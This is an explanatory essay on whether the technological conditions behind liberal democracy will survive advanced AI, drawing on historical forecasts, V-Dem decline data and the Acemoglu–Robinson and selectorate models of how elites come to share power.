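# Will the balance of power that today's technology supports survive new technologies?

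## What is being claimed about technology and the balance of power?

For most of recorded history, people lived under kings, oligarchs and other rulers they had not chosen. Liberal democracies, which answer to nearly all adults, became common only in the twentieth century. Scholars have attributed the change to religion, ideas, wealth, war and other causes, and many of their explanations involve technology. In these explanations, rulers who fought with mass armies needed willing soldiers, factory owners needed workers with some schooling, and governments with paper files and few inspectors needed people to cooperate.

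Some writers now argue that these needs were temporary. If machines take over fighting, work and surveillance, the people in power will have less reason to share it, and institutions that developed while rulers depended on everyone else may not long outlast that dependence. This is the contingency claim, which holds that the liberal democratic order depends on technological conditions that were not inevitable and may end.

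### The terms

A balance of power is a distribution of the means of coercion, production and organisation in which no person or group can impose its will on all the others. Between states, the usual example is Europe after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes how kingdoms built armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who then had to build armies of their own, until decades of war ended with states recognising each other's borders. Such a balance between states is compatible with despotism inside every one of them.

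Inside a state, the balance is between a ruler and the groups whose help the ruler needs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, by the philosopher Mathias Risse, uses an example from the political scientist David Stasavage. A ruler who could not tell how much a piece of land produced could not tax it without the owner's help, and if the owner could also leave, the ruler had to govern jointly with a council he did not control. Stasavage calls this "early democracy" and finds it around the world, not only in Greece. Some councils included much of the population and others only the elite, so even a balance inside a state can leave most people out.

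Technology can disturb the balance of power both within states and between them. Better writing, mapping and measurement helped rulers learn what their subjects owned, and Stasavage argues that this often undermined early democracy. On the balance between states, Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) groups AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology and observes that the major theories of military innovation have concentrated on much narrower developments.

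The liberal democratic settlement is more specific than a balance of power. It combines elected government, a wide franchise, the rule of law and protected individual rights. Switzerland has all four, but other countries have had only some of them. Sitaker (2021), in *Is liberal democracy's stability conditioned on historical conditions that no longer obtain?*, gives Singapore as an example of liberal rule without democracy and Indira Gandhi's India as an example of authoritarian democracy. The political scientist Helen Milner (2021), in *Is Global Capitalism Compatible with Democracy?*, treats political equality among citizens as the basis of the settlement.

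Law and office confer formal power, but actual power comes from force, wealth or organisation and can lie with different people. In *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2024), Paul Tucker, formerly of the Bank of England, gives the example of Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when voters formally elected members of parliament but the Duke of Newcastle controlled who won in several constituencies. The distinction matters because today's balance of power could fail without anyone abolishing it, as elections continued but decided less and less.

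Technology affects the balance of power through bargaining power, which is what a group can obtain because others need its cooperation or fear its resistance. Tucker defines meaningful resistance in economic terms as anything people do, actively or passively, that lowers the return a ruling group gets from ruling.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018). In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, he wrote that liberal ideals succeeded in the twentieth century thanks to "unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". The first of his two mechanisms is economic. He argues that ordinary people turned their importance to the economy into political power, and may lose that power as they lose their economic value. In his view, Russia, China and Cuba had revolutions because their economies relied on workers and peasants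 who had no say in politics. Many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 were in the opposite position, since they had a say in politics but worried that the economy was coming to need them less.

Harari's other argument is about information. Dictatorships concentrate decisions that democracies spread among many people and institutions, and with twentieth-century technology nobody could process all the information in one place fast enough to decide well. Machine learning improves with more data, so a state that pools its data on a billion people may now benefit from the centralization that used to be a severe handicap. This seems the weaker of his two arguments. Tucker attributes the Soviet collapse partly to incentives that conflicted with the system's professed values and to the secrecy officials needed to hide the strain, and more data would not obviously fix either problem.

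Tucker's version covers a longer period. He argues that for about three centuries technical progress and liberalism reinforced each other, because open societies rewarded investment and the new techniques tended to let more people resist. Merchants grew rich enough to press for rights. Factory workers, who had little power individually, organised and won group rights, then used those to press for the vote. Millions of clerks, a class that hardly existed a few generations earlier, became central to civil society and voted in large numbers. He now sees signs of a reversal, in which surveillance technology strengthens authoritarian governments and those governments pay for better surveillance. He presents this as a possibility ("might indeed already"), and his evidence comes mostly from China.

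Hammond similarly calls liberal democracy "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium", but he has a different worry about where new technology will lead. He thinks individual rights depend on a capable central state, so he fears AI that leaves liberal governments too weak as well as AI that makes some governments all-seeing.

### The argument and its three premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

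1. Technological conditions helped to produce the liberal democratic settlement.
2. Advanced AI will change those conditions.
3. Institutions follow conditions: when the conditions behind a political order change, the order changes too.

The conclusion is that the settlement will probably not survive advanced AI in its present form.

"Advanced AI" means AI systems able to do most of the work that now requires people, including military and administrative work. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, describes large-scale automation as particularly likely within the next five to ten years but gives no forecast to support that range.

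The conclusion needs all three premises. If the settlement came from Protestant theology, the common law or good constitutional drafting, and technology had little to do with it, then AI could transform armies and labour markets without removing anything the settlement depended on. Few scholars would give technology so small a role. The political scientist Carles Boix treats it as established that industrialisation reshaped political life by changing where people lived, what jobs they did and how well they lived.

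But "technological conditions" covers several conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Von Knebel finds support for the idea that rulers extended the vote to fill mass armies, and notes that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. He finds little support for the idea that privately owned guns frighten rulers into sharing power, since gun ownership and democracy are barely correlated across countries. If privately owned guns never protected the vote, then democracy loses no protection when drones make those guns useless. He also concludes that fear of being overthrown was probably not the main force behind democracy, but this goes further than his evidence. He studied only transitions that rulers led or helped along, leaving out revolutions, and rulers can fear things other than guns, such as strikes and crowds.

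The history could be right and the forecast about AI wrong. Skilled people might stay scarce and valuable. Von Knebel points out that human talent is still a bottleneck in developing AI, but adds that this does not necessarily require much of the population to be highly educated. Cheap autonomous weapons might reach groups outside government, in which case rulers would still have reason to appease the public, though they would also have many dangerous people around them. Harari allows that some new technologies may spread information and power, although he doubts that blockchain, the popular candidate when he wrote, will do so. For the forecast to hold, AI must change the conditions in a way that reduces what most people can bargain with.

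Even if institutions follow conditions, they may follow slowly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which summarises the work of Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, describes institutions as persistent almost by definition. The three economists studied European colonies. Where malaria and yellow fever killed settlers, few Europeans came, and the colonisers set up institutions for extracting wealth. Where settlers survived, many came, and institutions that served a broader public were more likely to follow. The difference still shows in institutions and incomes today, in some places hundreds of years later.

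That finding supports both sides. Material conditions shaped the institutions, which fits the contingency claim, but the institutions lasted long after the colonisers who set them up had left. Risse makes a related point about the present, that technological advances are less likely to undermine democracy where it is entrenched than where autocracy is a realistic alternative. But the laureates argue that extractive institutions last partly because powerful people profit from them and fear what reform would bring. That explanation gives little reason to expect institutions to last when powerful people would profit from the change.

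Von Knebel distinguishes what produced democracy from what sustains it. He argues that democracies arose because elites needed soldiers and educated workers, and because growing equality gave elites less to lose by sharing power. He argues that they lasted because they tended to grow faster, win wars and handle information better than their rivals. He calls the research on innovation hotly disputed and warns that modern democracy has not existed long enough to provide much data. The distinction is still useful, because a democratic state might do well even if the original causes disappeared, as long as it kept its advantages over rivals.

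The argument needs all three premises to be true, which also limits how confident anyone should be in it. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, would give all three together about 51 per cent. That figure is not the chance that democracy ends, because democracies can also collapse for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

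One claim is that technology alone determines politics. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held a similar view of the modern age. In Risse's summary, Ellul thought that industry and the military adopted automation because it was possible, whatever the people involved believed they were deciding. The contingency claim is weaker. New technology changes what each group stands to gain or lose by sharing power, but the outcome also depends on how well people respond. Hammond's example is the internet, which helped bring down governments in the Arab Spring. China's rulers studied those revolts, invested more in surveillance and other controls, and stayed in office.

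Risse borrows a distinction from Langdon Winner's classic essay on whether artefacts have politics. Some technologies have political effects that depend on their design, such as roads, which can connect people to jobs or cut them off. Others need a particular social order, such as atomic energy, which more or less requires industrial, scientific and military elites to run and guard it. Risse groups AI with roads and says it could greatly strengthen democracy, given the right efforts. If he is right, design and law can do much to shape AI's political effects. But competition between states limits their choices. The kingdoms that built armies before Westphalia left their neighbours little option but to do the same, and a government that would rather keep its people indispensable may find that a rival has automated first. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is over how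 much choice such competition leaves.

The other confusion is between democracy's origins and its value. Von Knebel writes that democracy's rise had more to do with the needs of elites than with any march towards justice. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that democracy lacks value, just as a medicine's military origins wouldn't show that it doesn't work. According to Risse, democratic structures give each participant at least some ownership of what the society does together, and lead many people to recognise one another as responsible agents. This value doesn't depend on democracy being useful to rulers.

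Tucker finds the link between the origin of political institutions and their worth in David Hume. Institutions begin in the mutual advantage of people who can harm each other, and people later come to value some of the rules for their own sake and calculate less crudely. This is a causal claim as well as a moral one. If enough officials, soldiers and voters care about the political settlement for its own sake, their caring helps sustain it, and might continue to do so after the mutual advantage has gone. Tucker does not rely on this. He says there are always free-riding knaves, perhaps most of all when technology is shifting the balance of power.

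### Good, stable, or better than what follows

Writers on this subject often confuse three separate questions: whether the present arrangement is good, whether it is stable, and whether its replacement would be worse. Sitaker distinguishes them unusually clearly. He thinks liberal democracy is vastly preferable to the other governments people have tried, largely because it has reduced war and mass killing. But he thinks it is stable only where liberalism is popular and where small elite armies cannot defeat large popular ones, and the system's merits do nothing to secure either condition.

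A political system can be stable without being good. Von Knebel suspects that autocracies that provide their citizens with basic services, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable kind, because they would have popular support without elections.

Most of the literature assumes that the replacement would be a dictatorship. Hammond's Foundation for American Innovation essay considers three possibilities: a high-tech anarchy, an all-seeing state, and a new "ordered liberty" in which governments adopt AI themselves and give up the functions it makes obsolete. Risse imagines, but is wary of, a system in which AI briefs every citizen, consults them on many issues and catches fraud immediately. He also mentions philosophers who defend features of the Chinese model, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore. She thinks modern democracy was wrong to concentrate on elected representatives,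 and that technology now makes small-scale decision-making by citizens more practical. Someone who shares Landemore's view could accept all three premises and be fairly cheerful about the conclusion, but would still have to explain why people who no longer needed the public's cooperation would agree to build such a system.

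## What does the history of democracy predict by itself?

One way to forecast the future of democracy is to ignore its causes and look only at how rare it has been and how long it has lasted. Forecasters call a prediction from the track record of similar cases an outside view. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel takes the outside view before turning to any theory, and it makes him pessimistic.

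States first emerged about five thousand years ago, and for nearly all of that time most of them were dictatorships. Little is known about Uruk, the first state, but the most common theory is that a small priestly class ruled it. Monarchy came somewhat later and lasted for thousands of years. Garfinkel counts a state as a proper democracy if elections at least indirectly decide its most important figures, a large share of the people it rules can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. By that standard, democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, with a serious reversal partway through, and the full liberal democratic settlement is even more recent.

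Democracy has spread and then disappeared before. Some small states in ancient Greece came close to Garfinkel's standard for a couple of centuries, about as long as the modern trend has lasted so far. Elsewhere too, premodern states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger states.

His other example of a trend that reversed is witch-hunting. It took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century, killed at least tens of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. But some trends last much longer. Christianity and Islam have not retreated after well over a thousand years, Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand, and the spread of states shows no sign of reversing. Garfinkel concludes that two hundred years of history is normally very weak evidence of what comes next.

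Suppose that in a thousand years there are at least a million people and they still largely govern themselves. He still estimates the chance that a substantially smaller share of them will live under proper democracy than people do today. He first put it at 80 per cent and later lowered it to 65 per cent, which he calls "mostly made-up".

The number depends on why democracy rose as well as on the historical record. If the cause was mostly cultural, Garfinkel expects democracy to fade at some point within a thousand years, as cultural waves usually do. If the cause was economic change, the forecast depends less on how common democracy was in the past and more on what future economies will be like. He thinks future economic changes are at best as likely to help democracy as to harm it, and he suspects that automation would harm it.

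He also says that no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted the recent surge in democracy. This counts against his method, because a forecaster who relied on the long record would have missed the largest political change in it.

### Turning an age into a probability

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, which gave him a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would stand for between two years and eight months more (if three quarters of its life were over) and 24 years more (if only a quarter were). It came down twenty years later, within that range, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future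 Duration from Present Age* (2000).

The general rule follows from the same assumption. Say a trend has lasted t years so far and will last L years in total. If we observe it at a random point in its life, the fraction already over, t/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another T years if L is at least t + T, or equivalently if t/L is at most t/(t + T), which has probability t/(t + T).

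A democratic trend that is 200 years old has a 200/1,200, or 1 in 6, chance of lasting another 1,000 years (the author's arithmetic, not Garfinkel's), and a 1 in 2 chance of lasting another 200. These odds depend heavily on when the trend began. The chance of another 1,000 years falls to about 12 per cent if it began in 1893, when New Zealand gave women the vote, and to about 5 per cent if it began in 1974, when Portugal's revolution started the latest wave of democratisation.

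Caves (2008), in a second paper also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that this use of the rule is mistaken. If we know only that something is in progress, we can say that it is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. But once we know its age, the fact that we observed it at a random time doesn't help us predict how much longer it will last. That prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last, given that they have already reached that age.

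Caves illustrated the point with the ages of 24 dogs, which he collected in 1999 from people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs were dead, and Caves would have won every bet.

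Gott's rule does work for a known age under one special assumption, that the chance of lasting at least L years falls in proportion to 1/L. This is reasonable for someone with no idea whether the thing typically lasts ten years or ten thousand. Caves thinks we usually know more than that about human institutions. With democracy, we at least have theories. If democracy depends on industrial economies that need large numbers of workers, its likely lifespan depends on how long those economies keep needing those workers, and we can't infer that from the past 200 years.

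The assumption of a random moment can also fail because people wonder how long democracy will last when it has just spread or seems to be in trouble. 1 in 6 is too high if they ask mostly near its end, and too low if they ask mostly near its beginning.

A long past can still be evidence of a long future, a tendency called the Lindy effect. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that experiments have confirmed it for some kinds of things and not for others. He shows that it can arise even when the risk of ending stays constant or rises, as long as we are unsure how large that risk is, because survival is evidence that the risk was small. The effect therefore doesn't require things to become sturdier with age, though many people assume it does.

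Suppose, for illustration, that democracy is equally likely to be fragile, with a 50 per cent chance of ending in any century, or robust, with a 5 per cent chance. A fragile system would survive two centuries 25 per cent of the time and a robust one about 90 per cent of the time. So after two centuries of survival, the chance that democracy is robust rises from 50 to 78 per cent, and the chance that it lasts another thousand years is about 47 per cent. That is far above 1 in 6, only because we started with different assumptions. Both calculations also assume that past risk is a guide to future risk, which would be false if the contingency claim is right.

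### Which cases are similar?

An early reader of Garfinkel's essay pointed out that it drew on two records. The first is how often societies have been democratic, which counts against democracy lasting. The second is how often trends that have lasted a couple of centuries continue. Garfinkel gave a few examples and said that such trends "often" reverse, but the reader noted that this could be true even if only 5 per cent of them did, provided there were enough trends. The reader knew of several that had lasted two centuries and then much longer, and suggested staying closer to 50/50 until somebody had checked how often such trends reverse.

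Garfinkel welcomed the objection and said a database of such trends would help. He suggested picking a few well-documented times and places and listing every trend that historians considered notable. For religion in the late Roman Empire, the list would include Christianity, which lasted, and worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which did not last nearly as long. He warned that historians may have recorded fewer of the short-lived trends, especially in older periods, which would make trends look more durable than they are.

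A century now may also not be comparable to a century in ancient Egypt. A trend that has lasted through two hundred years of rapid economic and technological change may be more robust than one that lasted through two hundred years of little change. But if change is at least as fast in the coming centuries, the trend will also face more disruption that could end it. Garfinkel thinks these considerations might cancel out.

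Another reader asked why the record should begin with states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that until about twelve thousand years ago people lived in largely egalitarian bands and made decisions together. On that view, the five thousand years of dictatorship are the exception. Manvir Singh and other researchers argue that many early foraging societies were larger, more settled and more unequal than Boehm suggests. The record could also be limited to industrialised countries. Democracy has been common among them, but there have been only a few dozen, over a fairly short period.

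To choose between these records, we need a theory of what causes democracy, because the choice depends on which features of a society matter for democracy. Garfinkel's choice of states is reasonable, because the question is about how states will be governed. But someone who thinks industry led to democracy has good reason to give the Bronze Age very little weight.

### The recent decline

The most detailed current figures come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. There were 36 democracies fifty years ago and 95 at the peak in 2016.

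The change over twenty years is larger when measured by population or by the direction in which countries are moving.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World population living in democracies | 50% | 26% |
| World population living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| World population in countries becoming more democratic | 11% | 5% |
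| World population in countries becoming more autocratic | 9% | 41% |

von Knebel writes that more people live under democratic governments today than ever before, but on these figures that is no longer true. Half the world's population in 2005 was more than three billion people, and Nord and colleagues now count 2.2 billion in democracies.

The population figures depend heavily on how V-Dem classifies a few large countries. It classifies India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, as an electoral autocracy, meaning that India holds multiparty elections but falls short on freedoms such as expression and association, or on the fairness of the vote. If India alone were classified as a democracy again, the share of people living in democracies would rise from 26 to about 44 per cent. The United States went from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2025, which is the main reason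 for the latest fall in the share of people living in liberal democracies. Democracy Without Borders' summary of the previous year's edition put that share at just under 12 per cent.

Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) finds that all the leading measures of democracy, not only V-Dem's, show the world becoming less democratic. It describes the decline as substantial, but also uncertain and limited.

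These figures show that democracy can retreat and that old, rich democracies can weaken, even if they rarely fall. They also show that decline can be hard to stop. Von Knebel cites a finding that only a fifth of democracies that begin to slide avoid breaking down. Brazil and Poland are recent exceptions, and 10 of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are recovering from an earlier decline.

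But we can't predict much about the next hundred years from these figures, let alone the next thousand. The world gained about one democracy a year from 1975 to 2025, and at that rate every country would be democratic by about 2115. From 2016 to 2025, though, it lost slightly less than one a year, and if that continued, none would be left by the early 2120s. Both projections use the same data, and neither deserves much trust. The 44 countries in decline also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they trade with one another, copy one another's laws and live through the same crises.

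V-Dem's data show two earlier waves of autocratisation since 1900. Both ended, and after each one democracy spread further than before. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the present wave worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, he also notes that it is moving more slowly and has usually involved less violence. The number of countries becoming more autocratic has fallen from 50 in 2021 to 44, but Nord and colleagues warn against reading this as a turning point. In Russia and Türkiye, for example, the process ended because autocracy had been established.

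People have misread such moments before. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel feared that democracy was "a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". Eight years later, 73 countries were becoming more democratic, the most V-Dem has recorded in the past fifty years. Garfinkel thinks commentators have repeatedly put too much weight on recent events, and he wrote in 2021 that the decline of the previous decade should change long-run forecasts only slightly. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021. The average country has become less democratic since he wrote, but 2050 is still more than two decades away.

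He also saw no sign that automation was playing a major role in the decline, and the timing supports him. The number of countries becoming more autocratic began to rise around the turn of the century, long before AI could do much of people's work. So the decline is not evidence that AI undermines democracy. But it is a problem for the contingency claim, because democracy has weakened in many countries whose rulers still need workers and taxpayers. Either the conditions that supported democracy had already begun to change, or they were never enough to sustain it by themselves.

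## Why would those in power ever share it?

Elites created most democracies, although they had the most to lose. Once poor voters outnumber rich ones, they can tax the rich and take control of the army. In the standard explanation of why elites would allow this, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people without votes can still strike, riot and revolt, and that elites sometimes extend the vote because no smaller concession would stop the unrest.

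### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), imagine a country with a rich elite that governs and a larger group of poor citizens with no say. The elite receives a share θ (theta) of the country's income and the citizens receive the rest, 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, they take everything, but the upheaval destroys a share μ (mu) of the country's resources, which leaves them 1 − μ. They gain if this is more than 1 − θ, which is true when θ is greater than μ.

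Suppose the elite receives 60 per cent of income. If a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of the economy, the citizens would exchange 40 per cent of the old economy for 70 per cent of it, so the elite has something to fear. If a revolt would destroy 70 per cent, they would end up with 30 per cent and do better to stay at home. Revolt is therefore more tempting in unequal countries, and in countries where it would do little damage. (The same letters mean different things in the pair's earlier papers. In 2000, μ was the share that survived a revolution, and in 2001 a low θ meant more inequality.)

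An elite that faces a real threat can use force, make concessions or give up power by extending the vote. It will use force only if it expects to do better than by giving up power peacefully. Otherwise it would rather make concessions, such as redistributing some income, because payments are easier to stop later than the vote is to take back. For citizens, this is a drawback of concessions.

### Why promises are not enough

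A lost war, a bad harvest or a depression may give citizens a temporary chance to challenge the government. An elite that promises during such a crisis to pay the poor for ever will have no reason to pay them once the crisis is over. Citizens can foresee this, so they may revolt while they still can. This is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. The same problem can arise when it is the citizens who expect to lose power.

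Extending the vote solves the problem because taxes then depend on the typical voter, who is poor, even after the protests end. The elite could try to take the vote back, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that by then citizens will have built parties and unions that depend on democracy, and will have more control over the army. It adds that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because comparing two dates would miss a collapse and recovery like Germany's.

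The elite can sometimes prevent a revolution by paying citizens instead of sharing power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) let q be the chance of a serious threat in any one period. If q is above a critical value, the elite has to pay often enough that citizens can count on the money, so it can keep power by paying whenever it is threatened. If q is below that value, only giving citizens the vote will prevent a revolution.

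An elite that pays citizens only when it feels threatened may have to share power if threats are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that democracy would be worth an extra 10 a year to each citizen, a revolution would be worth an extra 6, and the elite can pay each citizen up to 10 in any year when it feels threatened. If threats come in eight years out of ten, the payments can average 8 a year, and patient citizens will accept them. If threats come in two years out of ten, the payments average at most 2, and the citizens will revolt unless they get the vote. The critical value of q, the share of years with a threat, is 0.6, because the payments can then average 6 a year, which is what a revolution would be worth.

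So people who can threaten their rulers all the time may never get the vote, while people who can do so only occasionally may get it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Bismarck responded to unrest with a welfare state rather than a share of power in Germany, which had the strongest labour movement in Europe in the late nineteenth century. The example fits imperfectly, because German men over 25 could already vote after 1870, though only for a parliament that could not appoint ministers.

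The critical value rises with inequality, because the poor then have more to gain from a revolution relative to what temporary payments can give them. It falls, but not to zero, if each side can respond to the other's past behavior, because breaking a promise then has consequences. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018) is also useful for the exact algebra.

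Redistributing property may prevent unrest where yearly payments fail, since land is harder to take back than a subsidy. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared that communism would spread from China. In Acemoglu and Robinson's interpretation, both countries then stayed fairly equal, had little unrest, and didn't democratise until much later.

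The Academy uses a simplified version of its model to show how much depends on the commitment problem. In it, poor people who expect heavy taxes move their assets into an informal economy, where the assets earn less, and the country loses the difference. If both sides could sign a binding agreement, the elite would keep taxes low, and the poor would use their assets in the open and pay the elite something in return. Everyone would be richer, but the elite would never extend the vote.

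In this theory, citizens need the vote because they cannot hold their rulers to a promise. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, suggests that AI may make it easier for parties in a market to monitor compliance and commit credibly to contracts. If the same became true of governments, rulers could credibly promise citizens a guaranteed income without giving them the vote. But someone would have to be strong enough to enforce that promise against the rulers, and better monitoring does not give anyone that strength.

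### When the rich take power back

Majorities have a commitment problem too. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) uses it to explain coups. Poor voters would like to promise low taxes to an elite that might overthrow them, but once the danger has passed they can raise taxes again. The elite knows this and may seize power while it has the chance, even though a coup disrupts the economy and makes everyone poorer for a while.

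The elite gains from a coup when it would lose more income under democracy than from the coup. In a simplified example (the author's own), the elite is 10 per cent of the population and receives 60 per cent of national income. Voters tax all income at 30 per cent and share the money equally. The elite pays 18 per cent of national income in tax and gets 3 per cent back, so it loses 15 per cent of national income, which is a quarter of its own. Looking at one year only, the elite gains from a coup if the coup would destroy less than a quarter of its income. In symbols, the elite gains when t(θ − δ) > cθ, where t is the tax rate, θ (theta) is the elite's share of income, δ (delta) is its share of the population and c is the share of its income that a coup would destroy.

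If the elite received only 30 per cent of income, the same tax would cost it a fifth of its income, so a coup would have to be cheaper to be worthwhile. Voters in a more equal country would probably also choose a lower tax. This comparison covers only one year, and a coup that keeps taxes down for decades is worth much more.

Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect very unequal countries to move back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina had effective male suffrage from 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and restored it in 1946, 1973 and 1983. They also expect revolts and coups to be more common in recessions, when there is less income to lose. The coups in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 both came in hard economic times. Land reform can reduce inequality and so make later coups less tempting. But an elite that sees a radical reform coming has a reason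 to stage a coup before it happens. They think this is what elites did in Brazil and Chile, and in Guatemala in 1954.

Inequality gives the poor more to gain from a revolt, but it also gives the rich more to lose from democracy, which makes them readier to use force. A country that becomes more unequal can therefore get repression instead of the vote.

The type of wealth matters as well as the amount. Voters can divide up a landowner's estate, but people who can move their money abroad have some protection, because a government that taxes them too heavily may lose them altogether. Von Knebel, following Boix, gives this as one reason economic development made democracy less frightening to the rich.

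### What technology can change

The condition θ > μ assumes that revolts always succeed. The version below, which is the author's simplification and not Acemoglu and Robinson's, adds a chance of success, p, and assumes that citizens who fail end up with nothing. Revolt is now worthwhile when p(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ.

| | Elite's share of income (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | Chance of success (p) | Expected share from revolt, p(1 − μ) | Citizens' present share, 1 − θ | Does revolt pay? |
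|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Revolts nearly always fail | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.4 | No |
| The elite also takes nearly everything | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.03 | Yes |

At the starting point, the citizens' threat to revolt is credible. The threat disappears once the government acquires something that defeats nearly every revolt, such as much better surveillance. In the last row, revolts are just as hopeless, but the threat returns because the citizens have almost nothing left to lose.

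Technology can therefore have opposing effects at once. Machines that make revolts easier to crush lower p, and machines that replace workers may raise θ. It is also uncertain whether p will rise or fall overall. Goldstein and Salib accept that new technology could make a state much better at detecting a revolution before it starts, but they think cheap, powerful weapons could raise p.

Extreme inequality brings back the threat of revolt in the last row, but by then citizens can gain very little from it. The most they can obtain by threatening revolt is p(1 − μ). At the starting point that is 56 per cent of income, so the elite must hand over another 16 per cent to be safe. In the last row it is 3.5 per cent, and handing over half of one per cent is enough to remove the threat. Between these points, the elite can raise its own share from 60 to 96.5 per cent before anyone has reason to revolt.

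The example also leaves out the cost of force. An elite that could end the threat at the starting point by spending 5 per cent of national income on police would do that rather than give away 16 per cent. Cheaper repression therefore weakens citizens' bargaining power even if the government never has to use it. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed revolt or a long strike can still do a lot of damage, and an elite would pay something to avoid it even if it were certain to win.

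Rulers also influence which technologies come into use. In later work that the Academy describes, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites block innovations that threaten their hold on power, even when these would make the country richer. They use this to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised later than Britain. If they are right, an elite would have welcomed the technology in the second row of the table and resisted one that made revolts easier.

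### How many supporters a ruler needs

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers fear the people they exclude. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in 2003, focuses instead on the people rulers depend on. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office.

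Goldstein and Salib explain that the selectorate and the winning coalition are both large in a democracy, where the winning coalition is just over half the voters. Both may be small in a monarchy, where a few hundred nobles might make up the selectorate and just over half of them the winning coalition. Many autocracies combine a large selectorate with a small winning coalition.

Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as money, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads and education. Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000 (the numbers are again the author's own). He can divide it as cash among the supporters he needs to stay in power, or spend it all on a public good worth 5 to each person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, cash gives them 10 each, so he pays cash. If he needs 500, cash gives them only 2 each, so the public good is the better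 way to keep them. At 200 supporters the two options are equal, because cash also gives each supporter 5.

The leader ignores what the rest of the country needs. If 10,000 people live there, the public good is worth 50,000 to them in total. A leader who needs 150 supporters will still hand out the 1,000 in cash, because each supporter then gets about 6.67, compared with 5 from the public good.

The size of the selectorate also affects how loyal the supporters are. If a leader needs 100 people out of a selectorate of 10,000, a supporter who helps to overthrow him has about a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the next coalition. He will put up with a lot before taking that risk, so the leader can pay him less. In a democracy, a voter who changes sides has roughly an even chance of being in the next majority and gives up little by switching.

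Selectorate theory can explain why a government might treat people well even if it doesn't fear a revolution, but it doesn't explain how winning coalitions become large. The leader with 150 supporters would have to spend his budget differently if he needed 201, and he has good reason to avoid needing the extra supporters. Something else has to make him depend on more people, such as a war he can't win without them.

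Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why leaders in the far future would have less incentive to provide public goods. That is true if winning coalitions stay large, but less reassuring if new technology lets a ruler stay in office with fewer supporters. Technology could also make public goods better value. If the public good in the example were worth 20 to each person, a leader with only 51 supporters would provide it. People under such a ruler might live well, but they would have no way to make the ruler keep providing public goods.

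### What the models leave out

Both theories assume that people want income or office and calculate how to get it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that ideas had some influence, especially on votes for women, which cost the rich little. They doubt that ideas explain why poor men got the vote, because Rousseau and Paine had readers across Europe long before Sweden and Germany democratised. But this shows only that ideas alone were not enough. The model explains why an elite might offer the vote but assumes that the crowd will want it, although angry crowds can instead demand cheaper bread, a different king or the expulsion of a minority.

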